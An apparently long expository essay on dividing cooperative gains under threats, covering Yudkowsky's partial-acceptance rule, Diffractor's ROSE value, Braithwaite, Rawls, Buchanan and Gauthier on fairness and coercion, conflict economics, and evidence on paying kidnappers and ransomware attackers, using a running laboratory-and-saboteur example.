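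In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin (2024) explains a solution by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and decision theory. When two players are dividing $10, a player who thinks $5 is fair should accept an offer of $4 with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer, who would keep $6, can then expect slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, and would have done better by offering $5. An offer of $1 would leave the proposer with $9, so the player accepts it with a probability just under 5/9.

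These are the highest acceptance rates that still make a fair offer the better choice. A simpler rule would be to accept with a probability equal to the fraction offered. The best offer would still be $5, but the player would accept $4 only 40% of the time, so rejections would waste much more money.

The first version of this idea did not use randomness. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, considers two players who disagree about which deal is fair. One thinks 12 each is fair, and both would get 8 without a deal. That player should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and the other player 14, but could accept one that gives it 10 and the other player 11. Since 11 is less than the 12 the other player could have had, that player gains nothing by pretending to have a self-serving idea of fairness. Two players who honestly disagree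 still do better than they would without a deal.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) states this idea formally. Each player has a set of acceptable outcomes, in which it does not consider itself exploited. If, roughly, each player's acceptable responses change continuously with what the others do, then at least one outcome is acceptable to everybody. In one example, full cooperation would give two players 1 each, but each player thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each also insists that the other's payoff be reduced from 0.8 by 0.1 for every unit that its own payoff falls short of 1.1. They end up with about 0.77 each, so they lose almost a quarter of the possible gain because they disagree.

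We can illustrate the ROSE value with Chicken. Each driver might decide that the fair outcome is the one in which it wins the toss and gets 7 while the other gets 5. If each then prevents the other from getting more than 5, both get 5. They can see that this wastes 2 of the possible 12, and splitting that 2 equally gives them 6 each.

Partial acceptance works for threats too, but it can lead to large losses. In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver gets 5 if only the other swerves and loses 100 in a crash. Swerving 97% of the time is enough to lower an aggressive opponent's expected payoff to 1.85, below the fair payoff of 2.

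In variant A, suppose the outsider has bound itself to commit sabotage unless it is paid 35, and the laboratory thinks the ROSE share of 0 is fair. The laboratory can accept the demand with a probability of just under 2/9. The outsider can then expect slightly less than 0, but the laboratory can expect only about 50, compared with 85 if it paid for certain. If the laboratory thought 10 was fair, it could accept almost 4/9 of the time and expect about 60. A laboratory would do better to pay if it deals with only one outsider, only once, and that outsider has not taken its policy into account.

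In variant B, sabotage already gives the outsider its ROSE share of 15. Demanding more is therefore worthwhile if there is any chance that the laboratory would accept, so the laboratory must always refuse such demands.

The laboratory needs to know the outsider's payoffs to work out these probabilities. Samin advises it to refuse outright if it knows nothing about them. The laboratory also needs a view of what is fair. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, covers changes to bargaining procedures that don't require such a view.

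### The bomb in the group house

For larger groups, Diffractor first followed Harsanyi in setting each coalition against everyone else, and used each coalition's extractable surplus in the Shapley formula. This rule had most of the needed properties, but it could give a party less than its security level.

The counterexample is a shared house with a bomb in it, where the bomb counts as one of the parties. If the bomb explodes, everybody gets 0. Otherwise, the residents keep their much larger payoffs and the bomb gets −1, so someone has to put a dollar into it to match the 0 it can guarantee itself by exploding.

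Suppose two residents would each keep 10. The best total is 10 + 10 − 1 = 19. One resident alone has an extractable surplus of 10, because the other resident and the bomb are then on the opposing team, which would find it worthwhile to pay the bomb anyway. If the bomb joins the first resident, that team bears the bomb's loss of 1, and its extractable surplus is 9. The bomb therefore subtracts 1 when it arrives second. It adds nothing when it arrives first or last, so its average contribution is −1/3. With nine residents, it would be −0.8. The bomb would do better by exploding, so it would destroy the house under this division.

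The repair is to draw a random order of initiative for all the individual parties instead of dividing them into two teams. With three parties in the order A, B and C, the reasoning starts at the end:

- C would do what is best for itself.
- B commits earlier, and pays C just enough to do what is best for the two of them instead.
- A commits before both, and pays B just enough to join in a plan that includes A.

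These steps determine how much A can claim. B then guarantees A that amount in exchange for the plan that is best for A and B together, given what they must pay C. B keeps the rest. C guarantees A and B what they can claim as a pair and keeps whatever the best plan for all three adds.

For n parties in a given order, let V(a, b) be what the parties from a to b can secure as a team, once everyone before b has committed to a plan. Then

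V(a, n) = max over n's plan of the total payoff of parties a to n

V(a, b) = max over b's plan of [ V(a, b+1) − V(b+1, b+1) ], for b < n

The subtracted term is the payment that brings the next party into the team. Party b gets the largest V(1, b) that the earlier parties' plans can produce, minus the largest V(1, b−1) they can produce. The first party gets V(1, 1). A party's ROSE value is the average of what it gets over all the orders.

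If the order in the house is resident, bomb, resident, the first resident gets 9, the bomb gets 0 and the second resident gets 10. The first resident in effect transfers value to the bomb. The bomb gets 0 in every order, so it gains nothing by exploding, and the residents average 9.5 each.

The ROSE value for three or more parties cannot be calculated from one number per coalition, as the Shapley formula requires, because a party's payoff also depends on the order in which the others commit. The rule still meets close counterparts of Shapley's four axioms, so it must violate Kohlberg and Neyman's balanced threats axiom. A small example confirms this. One party can choose payoffs of −5 for itself and 5 for the other, or −10 for both. Neither the pair nor either party has any threat power, so balanced threats requires that both get 0, and the second party must pay the first 5 to avoid the worse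 outcome. The ROSE values are −5 and 5, with no payment.

### The honest baker and the ransom device

A rule that doesn't reward harm may also fail to reward help. One reader of the proposal gave the example of Bob, a baker with a finished loaf, who can give it to Alice or throw it away. The loaf is worth nothing to Bob, so under the ROSE value Alice pays one cent for it, however much she wants it. The outsider in variant A is in a similar position, since it adds 20 to the project and gets nothing.

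The reader's own reply was that Bob should telephone before baking. If the ingredients cost $1, Alice has to promise $1.01 to make baking worthwhile. If there is only a 50% chance that Alice will want bread, she can pay $1.01 either way or $2.02 only if she wants it. This covers Bob's costs but leaves almost no profit. Bob also has to find a customer in advance, which is easier for a contractor than for a shopkeeper.

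Bob does much better if a move can include a price. Diffractor notes that if an item is worth $5 to the seller and $13 to the buyer, and both must agree to the sale, the ROSE price is $9, halfway between. This is because a seller who wins the toss can commit to a price of almost $13, and a buyer who wins it can commit to just over $5. Similarly, a baker who could commit to either selling the loaf at a stated price or throwing it away would get half of what it was worth to Alice.

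However, a ransom demand has the same form. The axiom about costless destruction covers only damage that a party can add to any of its actions and that affects the victim equally whatever the victim does. A conditional threat harms the victim only for certain responses, so the axiom doesn't cover it and the party making the threat still gains.

Diffractor argues that the amount a threatener receives under ROSE depends on its own gain rather than the victim's loss. Suppose a laboratory can choose between two suppliers. The first leaves the laboratory with 100 and an outsider with 0, and the second leaves the laboratory with 90 and the outsider with 10. If the outsider becomes able to ruin the first option at no loss to itself, its ROSE value rises from 0 to 5, half of the 10 it would gain from the switch. The value is 5 whether carrying out the threat would reduce the laboratory's payoff by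 10 or by 1,000.

This limit is much weaker when the threatener can attach the damage to a payment, because the payment then counts as its gain. In the running example, the outsider's share depends heavily on what it can make conditional on being paid:

| What the outsider can make conditional on payment | Its share, variant A | Its share, variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 15 |
| Joining the project | 10 | 17.5 |
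| Joining and sabotage | 40 | 47.5 |

In the second row, an outsider that wins the toss in variant A can offer to join for 20 and stay idle if refused. It gets 0 if it loses the toss, so it averages 10, which is again the Shapley division. Salamanca, in *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game*, reaches the Shapley value by a related procedure that picks one party at random to dictate the deal, as long as the others are still willing to take part.

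In the third row, the outsider could own a device that automatically sabotages the laboratory unless the outsider receives 80. Meeting that demand leaves the laboratory with 40, the same as after sabotage. In variant A, the outsider gets 40, the average of 80 and the 0 it gets if it loses the toss. This is more than its threat value of 35 because the device never has to go off, so the outsider's cost of 10 is not counted. Both figures in this row match those from the worst-case rule in the second position.

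Whoever writes the list of possible moves therefore decides how much protection the ROSE value gives. If we let parties withhold help until they are paid, but not threaten harm unless they are paid, the baker earns a profit and the saboteur gets no ransom. We may well want that division, but the formula does not distinguish withholding help from threatening harm.

### When money cannot settle the difference

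The ROSE value is a single division when the parties can transfer payoff freely. If they can't, the rule uses an imaginary currency. We pick a possible outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, and use the trade-off between the parties' payoffs at that outcome as an exchange rate. We then calculate the ROSE values in this currency. If they match the parties' converted payoffs at the outcome we picked, that outcome is a ROSE point.

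In a two-party bargaining problem, making failure more painful often has no effect on a ROSE point. Suppose two people can divide 10 units, with no money changing hands, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Nash's solution and the ROSE point both give each person 5. If failure would instead leave the first person 100 units worse off, Nash's solution gives all 10 units to the second person. The ROSE point is still 5 each, because the most that either person could demand is still 10. A worse fallback for one person changes the ROSE point only if it changes how much the other can demand before that person would rather walk away.

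Every ROSE point is also at least as good for both sides as tossing a coin to decide who gets their favourite outcome, provided the loser can still walk away. Nash's solution does not always pass this test. Negotiators can use the test as a simple check on a proposed deal without calculating the formula.

However, the same bargaining problem can have several ROSE points, and Diffractor gives an example with three. The two sides may then prefer different points and need to bargain again. Diffractor suggests applying the rule to that second negotiation, and to a third if necessary. Each round should guarantee both sides more than the last, so that a breakdown wastes less each time, but this is a conjecture. The argument has not been worked out for more than two parties, and a stubborn party could still hold out for the last small part of the gains.

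### Proofs, gaps and later work

Diffractor proved that, with transferable utility and any number of parties, the shares add up to the largest total, change only slightly when payoffs change slightly, and never fall below anyone's security level. Adding buttons that unconditionally destroy payoffs does not change the shares, no matter how large the buttons are. Nobody gets more than the largest payoff available to them in the game before side payments, which is why the baker gets only one cent.

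The uniqueness result is firm only when one side can do nothing but pay. A similar proof exists for two active parties, but it uses less natural axioms, and Diffractor is not fully satisfied with it. There is no such result for larger groups. Nobody has proved that a ROSE point always exists when utility is not transferable, either. Diffractor has a general existence theorem for rules of this type, but the ROSE value fails one of the theorem's six conditions. That condition requires a party's share to stay above zero even when its own payoffs count for almost nothing in the imaginary currency, but under the ROSE value such a party also receives almost nothing for helping others.

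Diffractor later reported a possible successor that would resist conditional threats, then found that it had the same weakness. A second candidate provably avoids the problem, according to the same comment, though much of the work remained. Diffractor's posts through December 2024 do not include a version of it.

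## Is it fair to let threats set the shares?

A threat can work without giving anyone a right to the money it brings in, so the threat value may be a good forecast of what the outsider could extract from the laboratory but a poor guide to how the two should divide the 120. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s, starting with the case of two quarrelling musicians.

### Luke and Matthew

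Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, describes two neighbours who can hear each other play. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. Each likes best to play alone, and would rather listen to the other than have both play at once. But Matthew prefers both playing to silence, while Luke prefers silence to both playing.

Braithwaite wanted to advise them on how to divide their evenings fairly. The scores below put both men's preferences in a common unit and reproduce Braithwaite's answer.

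| What happens | Luke | Matthew | Matthew's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play | 1.25 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Only Luke plays | 8.75 | 3 | −5.75 |
| Only Matthew plays | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Neither plays | 2.5 | 1 | −1.5 |

If they cannot agree, Matthew can guarantee a lead of at least 0.75 by playing every evening, and Luke can hold him to 0.75 by doing the same. The threat value comes from this same contest over the gap between payoffs. The arbitrator then keeps the lead at 0.75 and makes both men as well off as possible by having them take turns. If Matthew plays on a fraction t of the evenings, his average score is 3 + 7t and Luke's is 8.75 − 3.75t. The lead is 0.75 when t = 26/43, so Matthew gets 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

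Suppes (1958), in a review of the lecture, credits the general method to Howard Raiffa. Braithwaite added the common unit, which assumes that each man gains equally by switching from his safest strategy to the one that best limits the other, while the other continues to play safe. Suppes doubted that the geometrical argument for this assumption would persuade the two bachelors. The choice of unit greatly affects the shares, because if Luke's scores were all a fifth smaller, the same method would give each man half the evenings.

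Rawls (1958) raises a more basic objection in *Justice as Fairness*. Matthew gets more evenings purely because he minds the noise less than the silence, and Luke would have the advantage if their preferences were reversed. In Rawls's variant of the example, Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. Luke now has nothing to threaten Matthew with, so on Braithwaite's analysis it is fair for Matthew to drum whenever he likes. Rawls concludes: "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness."

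Rawls thought Braithwaite was wrong to start from a particular dispute and take the parties' preferences and positions as given. Rawls instead imagines people who first agree on principles for judging complaints, knowing that the same principles will bind them in later disputes they cannot foresee. Matthew would then hesitate to propose that whoever minds the noise less should get more evenings, because his next neighbour might be a drummer who minds it even less than he does.

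This objection also applies to some rules that ignore empty threats. In variant B, the equilibrium fallback gives the outsider 47.5 because the outsider happens to profit from sabotage, and it is hard to see why that profit should entitle it to more. Rawls did not object to game theory as an account of how amoral egoists might behave.

Rawls assumes that people are equal enough in power that none can normally dominate the others. The argument may explain why the gains of a party that can dominate are unfair, but it gives that party no selfish reason to give them up.

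### Starting from conflict, or from a world without coercion

The economist James Buchanan and the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that self-interested people could agree on rules even if they were unequal. They disagreed about what each person should hold when the bargaining starts.

In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan starts from anarchy. People produce goods, steal from each other and guard what they have, until nobody can gain by changing how much effort they put into each activity. Buchanan calls the resulting holdings the natural distribution. Much of the effort spent on theft and defence is wasteful, so everyone can gain from a disarmament agreement, which gives rise to property rights. In one illustration, two people get 9 and 2 from conflict, and 19 and 7 if both respect the agreement.

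Nothing guarantees that people get to keep what they produce. Someone who lives better by stealing than by working will not agree to stop unless the others first hand over some goods. If one side is much stronger, the agreement may even be a slave contract, in which the weak work for the strong in return for a little more than bare subsistence. Buchanan uses this to explain how rights could arise among unequal people, and does not argue that the result is just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* notes that selling oneself into slavery is widely considered wrong, even when both parties would gain.

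In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejects both this baseline and Harsanyi's use of the threat point. Gauthier's proviso rules out bettering oneself by worsening the situation of others. It comes from Nozick's reading of John Locke, who held that anyone who takes something from nature must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Bargainers may bring only what they could have without breaking the proviso, which excludes gains from coercion before bargaining begins.

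If the parties split whatever cooperation adds equally, the three baselines divide the laboratory's 120 as follows, with the laboratory's figure first in each pair.

| Baseline | No deal, variant A | Division, variant A | No deal, variant B | Division, variant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's threat point | 40, −10 | 85, 35 | 40, 15 | 72.5, 47.5 |
| Buchanan's conflict | 100, 0 | 110, 10 | 40, 15 | 72.5, 47.5 |
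| Gauthier's proviso | 100, 0 | 110, 10 | 100, 0 | 110, 10 |

Buchanan's baseline also reflects what people spend on defence. Suppose the laboratory in variant B could prevent sabotage by hiring guards for 30. It would hire them, so conflict would leave it with 70 and the outsider with 0. Splitting the 50 gained from cooperation equally gives the outsider 25. This consists of 10 for half the value of its joining and 15 for half the cost of the guards that the laboratory no longer needs.

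### Masters and slaves

In his book, Gauthier argues against Buchanan with a story about masters and slaves. Force is expensive for the masters and painful for the slaves, so both could gain if the masters stopped using it and the slaves kept serving voluntarily.

Suppose a slave's work is worth 50 to a master, who pays 20 for guards. The slave loses 10 from the work itself and another 20 from the beatings and chains. Under coercion the master gets 30 and the slave gets −30. If the slave agrees to serve without guards, the master gets 50 and the slave −10, so each gains 20. But the slave accepts −10 only because the alternative under coercion is −30. Once the agreement removes the guards, the former slave can leave and get 0.

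If they started from 0 each, they could still trade. A wage of 30 would leave each with 20, and neither could do better by walking away.

Gauthier argues more generally that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable. It depends on ideology, entrenched historical circumstances or one side's better technology, and it may not survive if these change. People who will cooperate only on terms that satisfy the proviso will not keep agreements that reward coercion.

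Buchanan's account supports the opposite claim about stability. Anyone who gets less from an agreement than from conflict has a reason to return to conflict. Under Gauthier's baseline, the outsider in variant B gets 10, although it could earn 15 by sabotage. Buchanan also recognizes that people may break an agreement that benefits everyone. In the illustration with payoffs of 19 and 7, the first person could get 22 by cheating while the other complied, and the second could get 11. The prospect of retaliation may deter two people from cheating, but in a large group one person's cheating has little effect on what others do, so the agreement needs enforcement.

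Which argument applies depends on whether one side can still coerce the other after the agreement. If the masters keep their weapons, the former slaves may go on serving, and Buchanan's baseline predicts the outcome better. If the masters disarm for good, or the slaves can escape, Gauthier's objection is decisive. An outsider that loses its ability to sabotage a project by joining it is like the disarmed masters, so it should want its payment in advance.

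### Telling a threat from a refusal to help

Gauthier's baseline requires us to distinguish making someone worse off from declining to make them better off. This is hard because threats and offers have the same form. A robber and a company selling a life-saving drug can both tell you that you will die unless you pay, but the robber is making a threat, while the company may be making an offer.

Most modern discussion starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, Nozick compares a proposal with the normal or expected course of events. Refusing a threat would leave the recipient worse off than that baseline, while refusing an offer would not.

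"Expected" can mean what will probably happen or what morally ought to happen. In Nozick's example, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should beat the slave. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat.

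Suppose an engineer can resign from a laboratory, a patent owner can sue to stop it from using an invention, and a saboteur can smash its machines. Each act would reduce the laboratory's earnings from 100 to 40 and leave the person who did it no better or worse off. In each case, the disagreement point is 40 for the laboratory and 0 for the other person, so a rule that splits the gain from agreement equally gives the laboratory 70 and the other person 30.

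**Withholding one's own work.** The laboratory has no right to the engineer's labour, so on a moral baseline it starts at 40 and the engineer can fairly ask for 30. Nozick's test, taken literally, gives a different answer. The laboratory expects the engineer to stay and would prefer that baseline, so "pay me more or I will leave" counts as a threat. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) summarizes a similar problem raised by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before, but is only making a poorer offer.

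Alan Wertheimer, in his 1987 book on coercion, avoids this by asking whether refusing the proposal would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which often means asking whether the proposer would violate the recipient's rights. Resigning normally violates no rights, but it might if the laboratory had already paid the engineer to finish the job.

A refusal may also be harmful because the party refusing has already removed the other side's alternatives. David Zimmerman imagines an employer who offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island, while preventing anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman calls the offer coercive because the worker would have had better options without the employer's interference. Our engineer could have interfered in a similar way. Suppose a replacement could have kept the laboratory's earnings at 90, but the engineer deleted the manuals. If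 we measure the gain from 90, the engineer's fair share of it is 5 instead of 30.

**Suing over a legal right.** If the patent is valid, the laboratory was never entitled to use the invention for free, and the owner can claim 30 just as the engineer can. If a court would uphold the patent half the time, the laboratory can expect 70 without a deal, and the owner's share falls to 15. Even if the claim is certain to fail, defending against it might cost the laboratory 10, and an equal split would then give the owner 5 for dropping it. The law may allow the owner to bring that case, but the 5 is hard to describe as a reward for a legal right.

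Some demands are improper even though the threatened act is permissible. Kiener's *Coercion* gives the example of someone who threatens to report another person's crime unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting a crime and asking someone to join a trial are both legitimate, but threatening the first to obtain the second is blackmail. A moral baseline based only on whether each act is permissible would not rule out this demand.

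**Destroying another's property.** The laboratory starts at 100 and owes the saboteur nothing if we assume that it has property rights in the machines. Gauthier tries to derive such rights from the proviso. *Liberties, Not Rights* argues that the derivation fails because the proviso gives people wide freedom to use physical things but few rights to stop others from interfering. The laboratory may therefore need a further argument, perhaps from the law, to set its starting point at 100.

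In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman objects that a baseline built on rights turns every dispute about coercion into a prior dispute about rights. In the patent case, the laboratory claims all 100 if it thinks the patent is invalid, while the owner claims 30 if they think it is valid. The claims add up to 130, and both sides may sincerely believe they are only asking for their rights.

People can also agree that an act is permissible and still disagree about whether it should earn anything. Lehning's *An analysis of Gauthier's Reasoning about Morals* criticizes Gauthier for equating justice with not taking advantage. An engineer who charges a high price for a rare talent takes advantage of nobody in Gauthier's sense, but Rawls would want to know more before calling the result fair. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later passage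 in which Rawls groups natural endowments, wealth and political power with threat advantage, so for Rawls, removing sabotage from the negotiation would be only the first step.

### Deleting forbidden actions

If the parties can agree on which actions are wrong, they can delete those actions from the game and apply any of the earlier rules to what is left. The table shows the outsider's share before and after they delete sabotage.

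| Rule | Variant A, before | Variant A, after | Variant B, before | Variant B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat value | 35 | 10 | 47.5 | 10 |
| Equilibrium fallback | 10 | 10 | 47.5 | 10 |
| ROSE value, nothing conditional on payment | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| ROSE value, joining conditional on payment | 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 10 |

Deleting sabotage makes the two variants identical, because they differed only in what sabotage did for the outsider. The first two rules also agree with each other and with the Shapley division from the idle reading, since their disagreement was mostly about how to count sabotage. Deletion also separates withholding help from threatening harm, which the ROSE value's own formula does not do.

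Deciding what to delete is harder when an action is wrong only beyond a certain point. For example, the two colluding firms have monopoly profits of 100 and 64. In suitable units, the low-cost firm would sell 10 as a monopolist and 8 as a competitor, while the high-cost firm would sell 8 and 4. The threat value is based on each firm threatening to sell its monopoly quantity while the other does the same. If a law limited the high-cost firm to 4 units but left its rival free, the high-cost firm's threat value would be 24. A limit of 6 would raise this to 30, and a limit of 8 or more would give it the full 32. Hard competition may turn into extortion somewhere in that range, but the formula can't be used to find where.

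Deleting an action on paper also doesn't prevent anyone from taking it. The outsider in variant B could still refuse its 10 and get its security level of 15 through sabotage, which would leave the laboratory with 40 and reduce their combined payoff by 65.

A penalty can bring the real game closer to the edited one, but how large it must be depends on how the outsider bargains:

- An expected fine of more than 5 makes accepting 10 better than refusing and committing sabotage. However, sabotage still pays, so the outsider can credibly hold out for more.
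- An expected fine of more than 15 makes sabotage unprofitable. The equilibrium fallback then gives the outsider 10.
- An expected fine of at least 75 makes the threat worthless even to an outsider that can bind itself in advance, because carrying it out would cost the outsider at least as much as the laboratory.

These are expected fines, so if the authorities catch only one saboteur in five, the actual fines have to be five times as large. The last fine would then be 375, more than three times what the whole project earns.

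## Does paying for threats produce more of them, and does payment end them?

Fines deter an outsider that can already do damage. The rule for dividing the gains also affects whether an outsider tries to acquire that ability, and whether it makes new demands after being paid.

### The return on a new weapon

Suppose the outsider starts with a share of 10 and no way to hurt the laboratory, but can spend money on a means of sabotage. Under the threat value, each unit of net damage (the laboratory's loss minus the outsider's own cost) adds half a unit to the outsider's share. The outsider therefore keeps spending until another unit of net damage would cost half a unit to add.

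If building d units costs d²/200, the next unit costs about d/100. The outsider therefore stops at 50, which is the net damage in variant A. It spends 12.5 and raises its share from 10 to 35, for a profit of 12.5. Nobody uses the weapon, but building it leaves the two parties with a combined 107.5 of the project's 120.

The laboratory has a reason to spend money too, because it gains half a unit for each unit of net damage it prevents. In *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, Chowdhury (2025) finds that a defender can spend more on conflict than the attacker.

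The table shows what the outsider gains under each rule if it finds a way to do one more unit of damage or make one more unit of profit from sabotage.

| Rule | More damage, variant A | More damage, variant B | More profit, variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, outsider assumed idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equilibrium fallback | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ROSE value, nothing conditional on payment | 0 | 0 | 1 |
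| ROSE value, joining and sabotage conditional on payment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first row covers two parties. In the earlier example with A, B and C, the return depends on what the rule assumes about alliances. For each unit of harm that B and C could do to A by uniting, they together gain a third of a unit under McQuillin's rule, a sixth under the averaging rule and nothing under the externality-free value.

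Under the equilibrium fallback, the outsider's share jumps once sabotage would benefit it. In variant A, the outsider would therefore do better to find a way to profit from sabotage, such as betting against the laboratory's share price, than to build a bigger weapon. A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* similarly argues that this kind of fallback gives the parties a reason to change their own preferences before they bargain. The commenter does not think this is a strong objection, because the parties may have reasons to misrepresent their preferences anyway.

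The ROSE value gives the largest reward for making sabotage more profitable, because the outsider could collect that profit without any agreement. It also gives the outsider a reason to invest in ransom devices. In variant A, an outsider that can already make joining conditional on payment would gain 30 by making sabotage conditional on payment too.

### Guns and butter

Economists have studied this kind of waste since the 1980s, using models in which people divide their resources between producing goods and fighting over them. Jack Hirshleifer developed an early version. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) reviews a simple model in which two parties each have 100 units of resources and can turn each unit into either a gun or a unit of goods. They then divide all the goods in proportion to their guns.

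Each party buys 50 guns. Together they produce 100 units of goods and get 50 each, although without guns they could have had 100 each. Neither can safely disarm alone, because the other would then take everything.

Starting richer does not help in this model. If the parties start with 120 and 80, each still buys 50 guns and ends up with 50 units of goods. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer party has more to gain from taking a share of the other's output than from adding to its own.

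Being more productive is a disadvantage. If both parties have 100 units of resources but one can make four times as many goods from each unit, the productive party ends up with 83 units of goods and the other with 167. The productive party gives up four units of goods for every gun it makes, so it makes fewer guns. *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) likewise found that, other things being equal, the more a party's resources are worth, valued by their productivity, the less power it has. By the same logic, a laboratory that has to take people off valuable research to guard its machines is at a disadvantage against an outsider whose time has few other valuable uses.

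The parties buy fewer guns if the division of goods depends less on guns. Suppose a war would destroy half the goods, and both sides expect to settle without one. If they divide the goods in proportion to their guns, they still buy 50 guns each. If each instead gets what it could expect from war plus half of what peace saves, guns affect the division of only half the goods. Each party then buys 33 guns and gets 67 units of goods.

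*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) extends this idea to a dispute over land. It compares three rules, including an equal split of the gains over the conflict payoffs and a rule called equal sacrifice, under which both sides give up the same amount compared with the best deal they could hope for. Identical parties each get half the land under every rule, but they arm least under equal sacrifice, so both are better off. The paper suggests that norms against making threats can be beneficial for this reason, even if everyone keeps some weapons. Its simulations show that when the parties are very different, no rule may be best for both.

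This result does not help the laboratory much, because the rules all give the same division when the parties can transfer payoff one for one, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas note. To discourage the outsider from arming, the laboratory needs a rule that gives less weight to the damage itself.

### What happens after someone pays

A payment may encourage other people to make threats, or it may lead the same person to demand more. Studies of kidnapping and ransomware offer some evidence on both effects.

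Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared three groups of countries that differ in how often they make concessions. Their statistical model allows the rate of kidnapping to change at dates estimated from the data. They found that terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

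These effects are large, but governments chose their own policies. Countries that pay may have more citizens in dangerous places or face different terrorist groups, so a country that changed its policy may not see exactly the same effects. Refusing to pay also does nothing to deter kidnappers who mainly want publicity.

Ransomware gives better evidence on repeat demands. Criminals lock an organization's files, and sometimes steal copies, then demand money. In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) studied 481 attacks between 2019 and 2023, using records from the police and a firm that helps victims respond. Of the 119 victims that paid, at least 9 (7.6%) then faced another demand. After one company paid about €10,000, the attacker claimed this was the price per server and asked for about €1.3 million. The company refused and spent at least €2.5 million on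 recovery.

No victim in the data paid and was then hit again within a year. Meurs and colleagues think most attackers keep their word because cheating would make future victims less willing to pay. One company received only one of three keys, then got the others for free by pointing out that withholding them would damage the attacker's reputation. *Victim decision making during ransomware attacks* (2026), an Australian study based on interviews with 33 victims, supports the idea that reputation matters. The vast majority of those victims had refused to pay because they did not trust the criminals.

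Surveys by security companies are less reassuring. TechRadar's *Bad news — paying a ransomware demand might cause hackers to come back* reports on a 2026 Proofpoint survey of almost 1,000 security professionals, in which 37% faced repeat extortion after paying. Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks, and its survey may count more kinds of demands than the 7.6% figure includes. But that figure is a minimum from incomplete records, and attackers may have changed their behaviour since 2023.

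A survey by another security company, Barracuda, found that victims paid in 32% of all cases and in 37% of cases among organizations hit at least twice, according to ITPro's *Nearly one-third of ransomware victims are hit multiple times*. Payment may have attracted more attacks, but weak defences could also make an organization easier to attack again and more likely to pay.

Payment can therefore work well for one victim and still be bad for everyone else. When attackers reliably keep their word, victims have more reason to pay, which makes the next attack more profitable. An outsider that can threaten only one laboratory is less like a ransomware group, because it has no other victims whose trust it needs.

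The laboratory's best response depends on how many threats it expects. If an outsider in variant A has bound itself to demand 35, the laboratory loses 45 by refusing, since it ends up with 40 instead of 85. Each similar threat that the refusal prevents later would leave the laboratory with 110 instead of 85, a gain of 25. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if it prevents at least two later threats.

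A law can make the refusal more credible. North Carolina bans its public bodies from paying ransoms, and an official quoted in The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* argues that this removes the attackers' incentive. Meurs and colleagues object that a ban could ruin victims without working backups. They prefer a tax on ransoms or a cap, which would let victims argue that the law prevents them from paying more. A cap would also limit what attackers could gain by building more destructive weapons.

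### Promises that the stronger side will not keep

Two sides that want to settle may still be unable to trust each other's promises. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that this can cause war when the balance of power is about to shift, even if both sides know all the facts.

Suppose the laboratory and the outsider both want control of a project that will earn 100 a year for three years. This year they are equally strong. A fight now would cost each side 10 and give each an even chance of controlling the project for all three years, so each can expect 140 from fighting. From next year, the laboratory will be too strong to challenge.

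The laboratory and the outsider would both do better than by fighting if the laboratory paid the outsider 150 over the three years. But once the laboratory is stronger, it will have no reason to keep paying. The most it can pay this year is 100, which is too little to prevent a fight. If it could borrow 45 against its later earnings and pay 145 immediately, both would gain from avoiding the fight.

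Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that war can be attractive even without an expected shift in power. In their two-period model, the winner eliminates its rival and no longer has to buy weapons. If both sides value the two periods equally and guns are as effective as in the earlier example, both prefer to fight immediately when war would destroy less than a fifth of what they are fighting over. Caring more about the future makes them more willing to fight, because the winner's savings come later.

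A party that accepts payment for holding back has a similar problem. It can promise not to make another demand, but it can still do harm. In variant B, an outsider that received its whole 47.5 in advance could earn another 15 by committing sabotage anyway.

The laboratory could pay in stages, always owing the outsider more than 15 until sabotage is no longer possible. Sabotage would then cost the outsider more than it earned, so a second demand would be less believable. The outsider might worry that the laboratory would keep the last instalment, so both might prefer to leave the money with a third party.

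A deposit can serve the same purpose. This time, the outsider would lose its deposit of 16 for committing sabotage rather than for staying idle. Both methods depend on verification. If inspectors detected only half of all sabotage, the outsider would need more than 30 at stake.

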